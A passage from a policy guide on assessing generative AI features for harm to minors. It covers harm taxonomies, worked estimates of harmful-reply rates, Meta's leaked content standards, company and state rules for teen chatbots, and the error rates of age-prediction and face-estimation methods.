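The first step is to describe the feature in enough detail that someone outside the team could predict how it might fail. The description should cover what goes into the model, what comes out, what the company stores, who else receives the data, and foreseeable misuse. Potapov's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* offers a checklist from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation. The piece is partly a pitch for new members, but its examples are useful. Someone could use a text generator to write a blackmail message containing nothing explicit and send it on another platform. Adding voice cloning to a text product lets someone impersonate a person a child trusts.

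Potapov also warns companies with adults-only products that children may get in through a shared device or a borrowed account, and that an adult can use an image generator to make abuse imagery of a child who has never used the product. The list of affected groups should therefore include children who don't use the feature, such as classmates in an uploaded photograph. It should also divide child users by age band and list separately those below the minimum age, teens registered as adults, and minors already in distress.

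Account totals are a poor guide to how many minors will use a feature. In March 2023, about 25.5% of Snapchat's daily active paying subscribers in the UK were aged 13 to 17. Between March 1 and April 18, teens made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily users, according to figures Snap gave the ICO. An estimate based on the subscriber figures would have been more than a quarter too low.

### Lists of harms to children

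Published lists of harms help a team notice ones it would not have thought of. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) built such a list from five guides by the American Psychological Association, Common Sense Media and the Safe AI for Children Alliance, with six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships. To look for gaps, Kong searched two databases of AI incidents and kept the 90 of about 250 retrieved reports that were relevant to children. Most fitted the existing categories, which Kong attributes to how extreme reported incidents tend to be. The databases are therefore a weak check for slower harms. For example, probably nobody files a report when a boy gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers an AI character.

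Other researchers started from different material. Kong describes three of their lists, which appear in the table with Kong's own.

| List | Material | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Kong | Expert guides and incident reports | Only the education category has a test |
| Yaman Yu and colleagues | Reddit, incident databases and chat histories | No test set |
| Shaun Khoo and colleagues | Interviews and chat logs of middle school students | Handmade tests, which are slow to extend |
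| Junfeng Jiao and colleagues | Existing test sets, applied to two adolescent age groups | Those tests were not designed for child safety |

A company can list a category of harm and still fail to detect it, as Kong's test shows. Kong had a language model turn 13 education incidents into 65 harmful requests and added 65 harmless ones. Three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful requests. However, 37 of the harmful requests were about cheating, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would detect self-harm or sexual content. Kong also says that educators and other experts should help define what counts as unsafe.

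Yu's list is the most detailed, with 84 risks in six categories. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, used it to sort the findings of 100 studies and had to add categories for control over one's own choices, exclusion from technology and unreliable systems. Some of the harms were social. In classrooms, students began asking the AI questions instead of one another, and quieter students asked their teachers even less. An assessment limited to bad replies would miss this, because each reply might be acceptable.

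A company would do better to start with the 84 risks and explain each one it excludes than to start with six broad headings. Broad headings can combine problems that need different remedies. Kong's "harmful content", for example, covers both children seeing such material and people using the feature to make it.

### Estimating how often harm will happen

Companies often rate likelihood in words. In its fifth assessment, Snap used terms such as "remote" and "probable". On a large platform such words can mislead, so it helps to calculate the number of harmful replies as well:

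harmful replies per day = minors × conversations per minor per day × share about self-harm × failure rate

If the 20 million minors who use the invented feature each have three conversations a day, they have 60 million conversations a day in total. If 0.1% of those touch on self-harm, that is 60,000 conversations. If the feature fails in 2% of them, and each failure produces one harmful reply, minors receive 1,200 harmful replies a day, or 438,000 a year. That is one in every 50,000 of minors' conversations, a rate that a reasonable person might well call remote.

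The formula multiplies four inputs, so halving any one of them halves the result, but the first guess could be further off for some inputs than for others. The table changes one input at a time, using ranges that are also invented, and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Harmful replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors using the feature | 20 million | 15 to 30 million | 900 to 1,800 |
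| Conversations per minor per day | 3 | 1 to 5 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Share about self-harm | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.3% | 360 to 3,600 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.2% to 20% | 120 to 12,000 |

The company can count accounts, and within days of a small release it can measure how many conversations they produce. The share of conversations about self-harm is harder to estimate in advance. Survey estimates of how many minors use chatbots for emotional support range from about 3% to 32%, and only some of that use involves self-harm.

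The failure rate has the widest range, which the evidence appears to justify. Saha and colleagues cite a study in which companion chatbots failed to respond appropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to relevant support in only 10%. At 80%, the hypothetical feature would produce 48,000 bad replies a day. The comparison is rough because the simulated crises also included sexual assault and drug use, and an inappropriate reply is not always harmful. Still, a company that has not tested its own feature has no good reason to assume a failure rate of 2%.

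The failure rate therefore matters most in this example. It is also the only input that a company can reduce without asking children to use the product less or confide in it less. The total is 9 harmful replies a day if all four assumptions are at the bottom of their ranges, and 90,000 if all four are at the top. If an assessment gives only the middle figure, readers can't see how uncertain the company's estimate is.

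The daily total also doesn't show how often individual children receive harmful replies. Suppose one minor talks to the feature about self-harm every day for 30 days. With a 2% failure rate and independent failures, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Real failures are probably not independent, since replies can deviate from a company's instructions as a conversation gets longer. A failure rate measured in short test conversations could therefore be too low for the children at greatest risk.

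Severity needs its own estimate. A reply that explains a method is much worse than one that misses a hint and changes the subject. If one harmful reply in 100 explained a method, there would be 12 a day under the starting assumptions. The company should report those 12 separately, because they might justify delaying the launch even if it could fix the rest afterwards.

### Choosing safeguards and accepting what remains

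For each harm, the company then chooses safeguards and estimates how much harm will remain. Suppose it adds a classifier that recognizes conversations about self-harm and hands them to a more cautious system that never gives a harmful reply. Yu's classifier study, cited by Saha and colleagues, found that the best existing moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges. At that rate, 400 of the 1,200 harmful replies would remain. The classifier that Yu's team trained missed about one in nine, which would leave roughly 130.

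Both figures are optimistic because they assume the classifier's misses are independent of the model's failures. The classifier may miss a teenager who hints at suicide without using the word, and the model may also answer that teenager poorly. In the worst case, the classifier would catch only conversations the model would have handled well, and all 1,200 harmful replies would remain. The company has to test the classifier and the model together to find out how many would remain.

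The assessment should also record the evidence for each safeguard. In the research that Saha and colleagues reviewed, most of the measures against risks to young people were only proposals. Researchers had built a few and evaluated fewer still, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. The company can list an untested safeguard in the assessment, but it shouldn't lower its risk estimate because of it.

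The assessment should state the remaining risk as a number with a range, because an executive who would approve a "medium" risk without much thought may hesitate over 400 harmful replies a day. The name of the person who accepts the risk should appear next to the number, even where software carries out part of the review, as it does at Meta. That person needs the authority to delay the launch.

Finally, the assessment needs a date or an event that reopens it. Article 34 requires the largest services to reassess at least once a year, which is slow for a product that can change every month. Snap added voice messages to My AI between its fourth and fifth assessments, which were six months apart. A new model, a memory function, a younger audience or the removal of a safeguard should each prompt a reassessment before the change goes live. Some triggers can be numerical thresholds. For example,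 the invented company could reopen its assessment if more than 0.2% of minors' conversations touched on self-harm, twice the rate it had assumed, provided that someone is responsible for measuring this.

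## Deciding whether minors get the feature and what it may say to them

Once a company has estimated how much harm a feature may do to minors, it has to choose whether to exclude them, give them a restricted version or give them the same version as adults. Anthropic accepts only users who enter an adult's birthday, while OpenAI admits teens and gives them extra safeguards, according to Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026).

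### Excluding minors

The argument for excluding minors is that a company should have to show that a feature is safe for children before offering it to them. Senator Edward Markey (2025) made this argument in a letter asking Mark Zuckerberg to keep minors off Meta's chatbots until the company could show that the chatbots would not endanger children's privacy and safety. He wrote that chatbot use had grown so fast that researchers had little time to study its effects on young people. Meta had not answered his 2023 question about whether it had done such research itself, though it had confirmed that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations. Common Sense Media reached a similar view after testing products, and in 2025 it advised that nobody under 18 use Meta AI or AI companions.

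OpenAI objects that exclusion would leave teens unprepared. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) compares exclusion to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. OpenAI also reports that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That figure supports its case less than it seems to, because a teen who uses ChatGPT for algebra and confides in it the same week is still counted. Markey's proposal would also end the exclusion as soon as a company produced the evidence, so OpenAI's objection is stronger against a company that excludes minors and never does the research.

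A more practical objection is that excluding minors often doesn't work. Many children already use chatbots before the usual minimum age of 13, and those who lie about their age end up in the adult version. Stricter age checks would help, but adults would have to go through them too.

The invented feature with 20 million minors shows how much depends on what excluded minors do next. Suppose the company excludes them all, and 6 million stay by claiming to be adults. Suppose that if it offered a restricted version instead, 18 million would accept it and only 2 million would lie. Let *a* be the average harm to a minor in the adult version and *r* the average harm in the restricted one. In millions, the totals are:

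exclusion = 6a

restricted version = 18r + 2a

The restricted version does less harm only if r is below 4/18 of a, so its safeguards must remove at least 78% of the harm per minor. Few companies could show that today. However, if half of the 14 million minors who left move to another company's chatbot that is as risky as the adult version, exclusion leads to 11a of harm in total, and the restricted version needs to remove only 39% of the harm per minor. A company that counts only the incidents on its own platform will therefore overestimate how well exclusion protects children as a whole.

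Laws that ban minors from chatbots raise the same problems on a larger scale. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that bans cut children off from a technology's benefits instead of targeting its risks. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation, but prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Under Ambrose's proposal, parents could also set a "child flag" on a device to tell apps that the user is underage.

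The weakness of ITIF's plan is that it depends on parents. Many don't know that their teen uses chatbots, so they are unlikely to adjust any settings. ITIF's case against bans is therefore stronger than its case for leaving so much to families.

### Restricting the feature or treating everyone alike

A restricted version can give minors homework help without the riskiest conversations. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* says that ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult, and that teen safety comes before privacy and freedom when they conflict. Critics can argue that a teen version may give parents false confidence, as many of Instagram's teen safety tools did. The best way to address this concern is to publish how often the teen version fails. OpenAI has started doing this by adding tests of its under-18 rules to its system cards, the documents that describe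 a model's safety testing.

Semafor also objects that teens have little incentive to give their real age or connect a parent's account. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the restricted version useful for what most teens want. If that version refuses to discuss a war for a history essay, more teens will claim to be 18.

The main arguments for giving everyone the same version are privacy and access to information. Nobody has to prove their age, and a 17-year-old with an urgent question about contraception or a drug overdose gets a full answer. Ambrose's list of policies to avoid includes age checks for all users and restrictions on content, although the child flag would still block minors from age-restricted material. One objection is that the adult version of some products includes sexual role-play. A company can avoid this problem by applying the children's rules to everybody,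 but then adults lose features they may legally use.

A company can exclude minors from some parts of a product and not others. Excluding minors, like limiting their time, is easier to defend for AI characters than for general assistants that also help with homework. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teens' access to its AI characters but let them keep using its assistant.

### Meta's content standards

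A platform that lets minors use a generative AI feature needs written rules for what the feature may say to them. In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's rules in a report that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules were in an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

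The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child in terms that showed the child was attractive. One example of an acceptable reply adoringly praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 in terms that indicated sexual desirability.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised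 some other passages Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

Ten senators from both parties then asked Meta which people or teams had to approve its rules for minors. Their letter, U.S. Senate (2025), also cited reporting that Meta's leaders had grown impatient with product managers for being too cautious and adding safety measures that made chatbots "boring". Markey asked how examples got into the standards and whether the company's red teams used the document. He also pointed out that the standards repeatedly used children under 13 in examples, even though Meta officially bans them. Rules for these children are sensible because some get in anyway, but the right response to an apparent eight-year-old would have been to end the conversation.

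Outsiders can't tell whether three departments and an ethicist missed the passages as errors or read them and agreed. An oversight is possible, since Snap repeatedly recorded the "high" rating by mistake.

The way Meta wrote the rules probably made such a mistake more likely. Under the standards, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A minimum standard like this makes sense for moderators deciding whether to delete a user's post, but it works badly for training a model, because a contractor who marks a borderline reply as acceptable does not train the model to avoid it. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School made a related point when she told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from the platform producing it.

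Examples can also override the principle they are meant to illustrate. Meta had a general policy against sexualizing children, but a contractor grading a specific reply will look for the most similar example, and here the example contradicted the policy. Examples also leave gaps. The limit on sexual descriptions that Reuters quoted covered only children under 13, so it gave no guidance on a 14-year-old.

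Companies still need examples, since "age-appropriate" means little to a contractor without them. A safer format would state each rule's purpose first, then show a good reply and a forbidden one, with the reason for each. Someone who did not write the examples should then check them for conflicts with the general policy.

### What the companies' rules say now

OpenAI, Google and Meta have since published descriptions of their rules for minors. The OpenAI column draws on *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced the teen accounts of August 2026. The Google column draws on *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, and the Meta column on *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), a post by the heads of Instagram and of AI at Meta.

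| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | No romantic role-play or romantic language | No simulated romantic relationships or flirting | Only AI characters about subjects such as school, sports and hobbies, not romance |
| Claims of feelings | May not imply feelings or consciousness | No explicit claims of sentience | No stated rule |
| Self-harm | Extra care, with encouragement to seek help offline | No harmful content; a block or a safer reply | No age-inappropriate discussion or encouragement; directs teens to expert help when appropriate |
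| Body image | Extra care with body image and disordered eating | Limits on content that depicts or promotes disordered eating or dangerous exercise | No age-inappropriate discussion of disordered eating |
| Secrecy | Extra care when a teen asks to keep unsafe behavior secret | No stated rule | No stated rule |

A chatbot that tells a lonely teenager "I missed you today" might comply with Google's rule on claims of sentience as written, because it has made no explicit claim, but it would break OpenAI's rule. On the other subjects, OpenAI often promises only "extra care", which is hard to test. CW Pakistan gives a more specific example from OpenAI's rules, in which ChatGPT steers a teen who wants a "comic book" physique away from steroids and extreme bulking.

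For content in general, Meta instead says its chatbots should not give teens a reply that would feel out of place in a film suitable for ages 13 and up. Parents can easily understand this standard, but a film has a fixed script and doesn't respond to the viewer. Characters in such a film often declare their love for each other, but a chatbot using the same words would be addressing a 13-year-old directly. In April 2026, Meta added a note that social media and movies differ in many ways and that the US film industry's ratings body does not endorse its settings.

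Snap's rules are harder to compare. Its fifth risk assessment of My AI mentioned age-appropriate instructions to the model, but readers can't tell from that phrase whether My AI may play the role of a user's boyfriend.

These all describe how the companies want their products to behave, as OpenAI says explicitly about its under-18 principles. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and that the company had deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

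### What the laws require

Until recently, a US company could make most of these choices freely. California changed that with SB 243, which the governor announced on October 13, 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires companies to have a protocol for companion chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

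California's governor signed a much more detailed law on September 10, 2026. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward users under 18. New York followed on October 28 with *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which bans 12 "unsafe" features.

| Subject | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B |
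|---|---|---|
| Romance | No expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child | No implying a personal relationship with the user |
| Claims of feelings | No claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | No suggesting that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions |
| Self-harm | No encouragement; a crisis protocol | No promoting or facilitating it |
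| Body image | No encouraging disordered eating | No promoting or facilitating disordered eating |
| Secrecy | No encouraging a child to hide use, or discouraging them from telling an adult about health or safety concerns | No encouraging secrecy about the chats, isolation or avoidance of help |
| Praise | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Main start date | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

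Both laws cover more than AI characters. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which Eichen and Leong expect to include some general assistants. New York's covers generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would cover tutoring and homework tools. The final law exempts customer service, research and technical assistance tools if they cannot respond on other topics. That may exempt a narrow study tool, but a general assistant that also helps with homework remains covered.

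Minors can still use a covered tool, but it has to behave differently. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supports the New York bill, arguing that it makes AI safer for children by removing particular features. Even so, the bill could severely restrict AI characters. Read literally, its rule on fictional characters would stop a chatbot from playing Sherlock Holmes for a 12-year-old, because Holmes is human. A chatbot that calls itself the user's tutor or coach might also break the rule against implying a professional relationship.

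The two states also treat mistakes differently. Under California's law, a company can argue that it took reasonable measures even though a bad reply got through. New York's law doesn't mention reasonable measures, and it allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The hypothetical feature in the earlier example failed minors 200 times a day. If one in 20 of its minor users lived in New York, it would fail ten times a day there, and the company could owe up to $250,000 a day if a court counted each failure as a violation. California's maximum is $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can also sue.

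New York's rule on memory could make some minors less safe. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if it learned this more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. This prevents a character from using an old breakup to deepen an attachment. It also seems to prevent a chatbot from responding more carefully to a girl who mentioned suicide the day before, because the law has no exception for safety. California turns memory off by default, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17, but expressly exempts information needed to keep the child safe. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns. The argument is sound, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in memory. New York's attorney general can write rules under the law and would do well to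 address this problem.

California's timetable appears to leave a six-month gap in its protections for minors. SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, but most of the new rules don't start until July 1. Until then, neither law would specifically require a chatbot company to prevent sexually explicit replies to minors, although the duty to have a suicide protocol would continue. It would be a foolish risk for a company to remove its safeguards in January because of this gap, especially since other laws still apply.

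Australia's approach focuses on harmful content. In September 2025, its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered codes that require AI companion services to keep children away from material such as sexually explicit content and the encouragement of self-harm. The codes took effect in March 2026.

Under these laws, a company will not be able to give minors in New York or California an adult version that flirts or claims to have feelings. It can still offer everyone a single version that follows the children's rules, and SB 1119 expressly allows this as an alternative to finding out each user's age.

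### A romantic story for a 15-year-old

If a 15-year-old asks for a romantic story, each of these rules requires the chatbot to refuse to make it sexually explicit. What else the chatbot may write depends largely on who is in the story.

OpenAI's and Meta's rules both seem to allow a story about two classmates who have their first kiss at a school dance. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teens. The more sensible reading is that ChatGPT shouldn't direct such language at the user, though read literally, the rule could also exclude a love letter between the characters. The story is easy to approve under Meta's film guide, since many films for 13-year-olds contain a first kiss.

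Now suppose the teenager asks the chatbot to play the classmate and speak to them directly. OpenAI's rules prohibit this, according to CW Pakistan, because ChatGPT may not act as a teen's romantic partner or describe physical closeness with them, even in fiction. Meta's published rules are less clear. They keep romance out of the AI characters open to teens, but the main guide for its assistant is the film comparison, which doesn't address this case because films don't cast the viewer as the love interest. Both state laws would prohibit the role-play, California's because the chatbot would be simulating romantic interest in a child and New York's because it would be playing a human character.

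A chatbot can decline a request kindly. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), parents and experts in developmental psychology reviewed real conversations between young people and AI characters. Both groups saw some value in rehearsing relationships if the content suited the user's age, and they preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals. A soft stop here could be the chatbot saying that it won't play a romantic partner and offering to continue the story with two fictional classmates. The study had only 21 participants in its main round and no teenagers, so it can't show whether a teen would accept the offer or go to another chatbot.

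The participants also cared about the character's age. A story in which the love interest is a 30-year-old teacher needs a different response from one about a classmate, even without physical contact. Neither company's published rules mention such an age gap, so their staff would need an example with an explanation.

Parents tended to treat a single flirtatious exchange as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time. One story about a school dance would probably not alarm the experts, but they might worry about a teenager who asks for one every night and has stopped seeing friends. A rule that judges each reply separately would approve all of those stories and miss the pattern.

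## Finding out which users are minors

A rule about romantic stories protects a 15-year-old only if the company treats that user as a minor. To identify minors, companies ask for a date of birth, accept an age from a parent or device, predict age from behavior, estimate it from a face or check an identity document. All of these methods misclassify some users, so some minors get the adult version and some adults lose functions they are legally allowed to use.

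### Birthdays, parents and app stores

Asking for a birthday costs platforms almost nothing and requires little personal information from users. Most of the errors are children classified as adults, because only children can gain access by lying. If the form rejects a child and then allows a second try, the child learns which answer to give.

An age that comes from a parent or a device doesn't depend on the child's honesty. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists age data from a trusted device as one method. Ambrose's proposed "child flag" would work this way, and a phone or app store can also pass on an exact age that a parent has set. The method still depends on parents, and one mistake spreads to every app. Some parents will enter the wrong birth year so that a child can download a game, and on a shared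 tablet the chatbot may receive the age of whoever set it up.

### Predicting age from behavior

Age prediction requires no extra steps from the user. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT's model combines a user's stated age with how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The hardest cases are probably people whose habits resemble those of another age group. A 19-year-old who asks for help with calculus every evening looks much like a 17-year-old, and a teen on a parent's old account looks like an adult.

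In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether ChatGPT users are under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August, ChatGPT has automatically put users in the teen version if they say they are 13 to 17 or the model estimates that they are minors. The estimate can override a stated adult birthday. It can also change, so an adult may lose the full version after months of using it. When the model isn't confident or lacks information, OpenAI's policy is to apply the safer version.

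Meta also applies its teen protections to users who say they are adults but whom it suspects are teens. It used the same technology to decide who would lose access to AI characters in January 2026. Mosseri and Wang don't explain which signals the model uses, what happens when it is unsure, how often it is wrong or how an adult can appeal.

OpenAI's two descriptions of its system don't give error rates either, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a March 2026 summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million weekly users under 18, that would be about 12 million minors. The summary doesn't give a rate for adults classed as minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were stuck in the teen version after the global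 rollout. A company can lower either error rate by letting the other rise, so one rate is weak evidence of accuracy.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside test published in October 2026, gave a worse impression. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Testers don't behave quite like teenagers, and the result is not an error rate for real users. Still, "I'm 13" is about as clear a signal as a conversation can contain, and failing to act on it is hard to reconcile with a policy of choosing the safer version when in doubt. Some adults will write it as a joke or in a story, but they can appeal if they are moved to the teen version.

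### Estimating age from a face

Much better independent figures exist for estimating age from faces, because NIST tests developers' algorithms on about 11 million official photographs of people whose ages it knows. In the results updated on August 28, 2025, the algorithms' average errors for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years on photographs taken in immigration offices. Even the best algorithms can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so services add a buffer. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, users pass only if the algorithm estimates they are at least 25, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way.

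The table shows, for four of the algorithms, the share of people at each age who passed that test. The figures come from the same immigration office photographs and are averaged across both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Developer | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second version) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Yoti (third version) | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
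| Jumio | 3.7% | 7.9% | 11.5% | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| AIlu | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

A company that announces "facial age estimation" has revealed little about how well it will work, since AIlu's algorithm passed about 27 times as many 17-year-olds as Idemia's. Results also depend on the buffer, which is how far above 18 the required estimate is set. When NIST raised the required estimate from 25 to 28, the share of 17-year-olds who passed Yoti's test fell from 6.7% to 1.9%, but the share of adults who needed another proof of age rose from 9.2% to 15.2%. The adult figures give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so a chatbot with mostly young users would have to ask a larger share of its adults for another proof.

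Most of these algorithms protect girls less than boys. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed a larger share of girls than boys under Challenge 25. Yoti's third version passed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. Results also varied by region of birth, so a company should test an algorithm on people like its own users before relying on an average.

Results on a real platform could easily be worse. Hanaoka and colleagues found that more minors passed when the photographs were of lower quality, and a selfie taken in a dark bedroom is unlikely to be as clear as an immigration office portrait. They did not test makeup, disguises or live sessions in which people can try again. When they ran the algorithms on a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the age estimates varied considerably even while he was almost still. A teen with unlimited retakes may need only one frame with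 a high enough estimate to pass, so a company should limit the number of attempts.

Developers have since submitted newer algorithms. In NIST's results of May 15, 2026, the lowest share of minors passing Challenge 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article doesn't give this figure by age, so it may not be comparable with the table. It also reports that an algorithm from Entrust wrongly held back 6.0% of women, the lowest rate so far for women, and 12.8% of men, the second-lowest for men. Algorithms that overestimate the age of women and girls would produce both this gap and the higher pass rates for girls.

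### Identity documents and appeals

An identity document gives an exact date of birth, so its typical errors come from how people use it. A teen may borrow an older sibling's license, and an adult may have no document or refuse to upload one. In 2024, Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon* reported that face estimation with suitable thresholds could be as effective as checking a birth date on a document. This slightly overstates face estimation's effectiveness, because a document can clear a 19-year-old whom a face check with a Challenge 25 threshold would usually reject.

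OpenAI uses documents mainly for appeals. When the model moves an adult to the teen version, the adult keeps their account and receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT. Users can stay on the teen version without appealing. To appeal, an adult verifies their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona checks the birth date on any document and compares the photograph with a selfie, which makes it harder to use someone else's document. Once Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age.

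The selfie check is likely to work worst for adults just over 18, who need it most because prediction from behavior probably makes most of its mistakes with them. A face check with a buffer rejects most people that age. Under Challenge 25, even 20-year-olds would pass Idemia's test only about one time in ten, and the rest would need a document. A lower threshold would let more young adults pass, but it would also let more 17-year-olds back into the adult version. OpenAI's help page gives neither Persona's threshold nor its error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many minors pass the selfie check.

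### Detecting minors from a conversation

A chatbot inside another company's app may have access to only the conversation, not any account history. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a language model could tell from several turns of dialogue that the current speaker was under 18.

The system first decides whether there is good reason to ask about age, since a mention of school or a sad message shouldn't be enough. It then collects clues, such as a school timetable, an exam or a rent payment, and must support each one with quotations from the dialogue. It must also check that each clue describes the user now, because an adult might describe a child's homework or remember their own school days.

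The researchers built 8,328 synthetic Chinese dialogues. They based about half on anonymized requests for emotional support and generated the rest from the topics of school textbooks, adult courses and exams. The 1,665 test dialogues included 833 with minors and 832 with adults, and no speaker directly stated an age or school stage. The system found 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the speakers it flagged were minors. The same language model with a simpler prompt found 88.2% of the minors, but only 83.2% of its flags were correct, so the system's extra structure mostly reduced the number of adults mistaken for minors.

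People find this hard too. Fifty adults without special training read 40 dialogues, most of them chosen to be difficult, and classified 72.6% correctly on average. On the borderline cases they got 54.8% right, barely better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using the system's output alone to trigger serious automated actions, because it doesn't verify anyone's legal age. They want human review and a way to appeal in uncertain cases. The system classifies a speaker as an adult when the dialogue contains too little evidence that the speaker is a minor, so the adult label doesn't establish that the speaker is an adult. An AI feature could reasonably decline to flirt with a user based on the system's output, but it would be reckless for a platform to close an account on that basis.

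### What the errors add up to

The invented feature has 200 million accounts, of which 20 million belong to minors and 180 million to adults. Suppose its age prediction catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

minors found = 20 million × 0.90 = 18 million

adults restricted = 180 million × 0.05 = 9 million

share of flags that are wrong = 9 / (18 + 9) = one in three

The system misses the other 2 million minors. Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, flagging even a small percentage of adults as minors produces many errors.

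The company can change the threshold, the score at which it treats an account as a minor's. The table adds two other settings, also with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 1% | 5 million | 1.8 million | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 2 million | 9 million | 33% |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 0.6 million | 27 million | 58% |

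Moving from the high threshold to the middle one restricts 2.4 more adults for each additional minor found, and moving from the middle to the low one restricts about 13. Restricting 13 adults to protect one child from serious harm may be acceptable if the adults only lose access to graphic violence and romantic role-play until they appeal, but it almost certainly isn't if a flag closes their accounts. A company can therefore use several thresholds, with a low one for refusing sexual content and a much higher one for demanding proof of age.

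Money can also influence the choice of threshold. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements in accounts that it places in the teen version, so a lower threshold may reduce its advertising revenue. The people responsible for that revenue should therefore not set the threshold.

A test with a larger share of minors than a real platform can also make a system look better than it would be on that platform. In the dialogue study, where half of the speakers were minors, the system wrongly flagged about 6.2% of the adults. With the same error rates, it would find 18.1 million minors on the invented platform and restrict 11.1 million adults. Only 62% of its flags would be correct, compared with 93.6% in the test. The true share could be higher, because the researchers chose adults who were easy to mistake for minors, or lower, because real conversations are messier than synthetic ones. Human reviewers could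 not check 11 million adults, so most appeals would have to go through another automated system.

A model can also have a high catch rate without finding any minors that a birthday question would miss. In the earlier example of a restricted version, 18 million minors gave their true age and 2 million lied, so asking for a birthday would catch 90% of minors without any prediction. A company should report separately how many of the minors who claim to be adults its model finds. The Decoder's summary doesn't make clear whether OpenAI's 12% was calculated from all minors or only from those who claimed to be adults.

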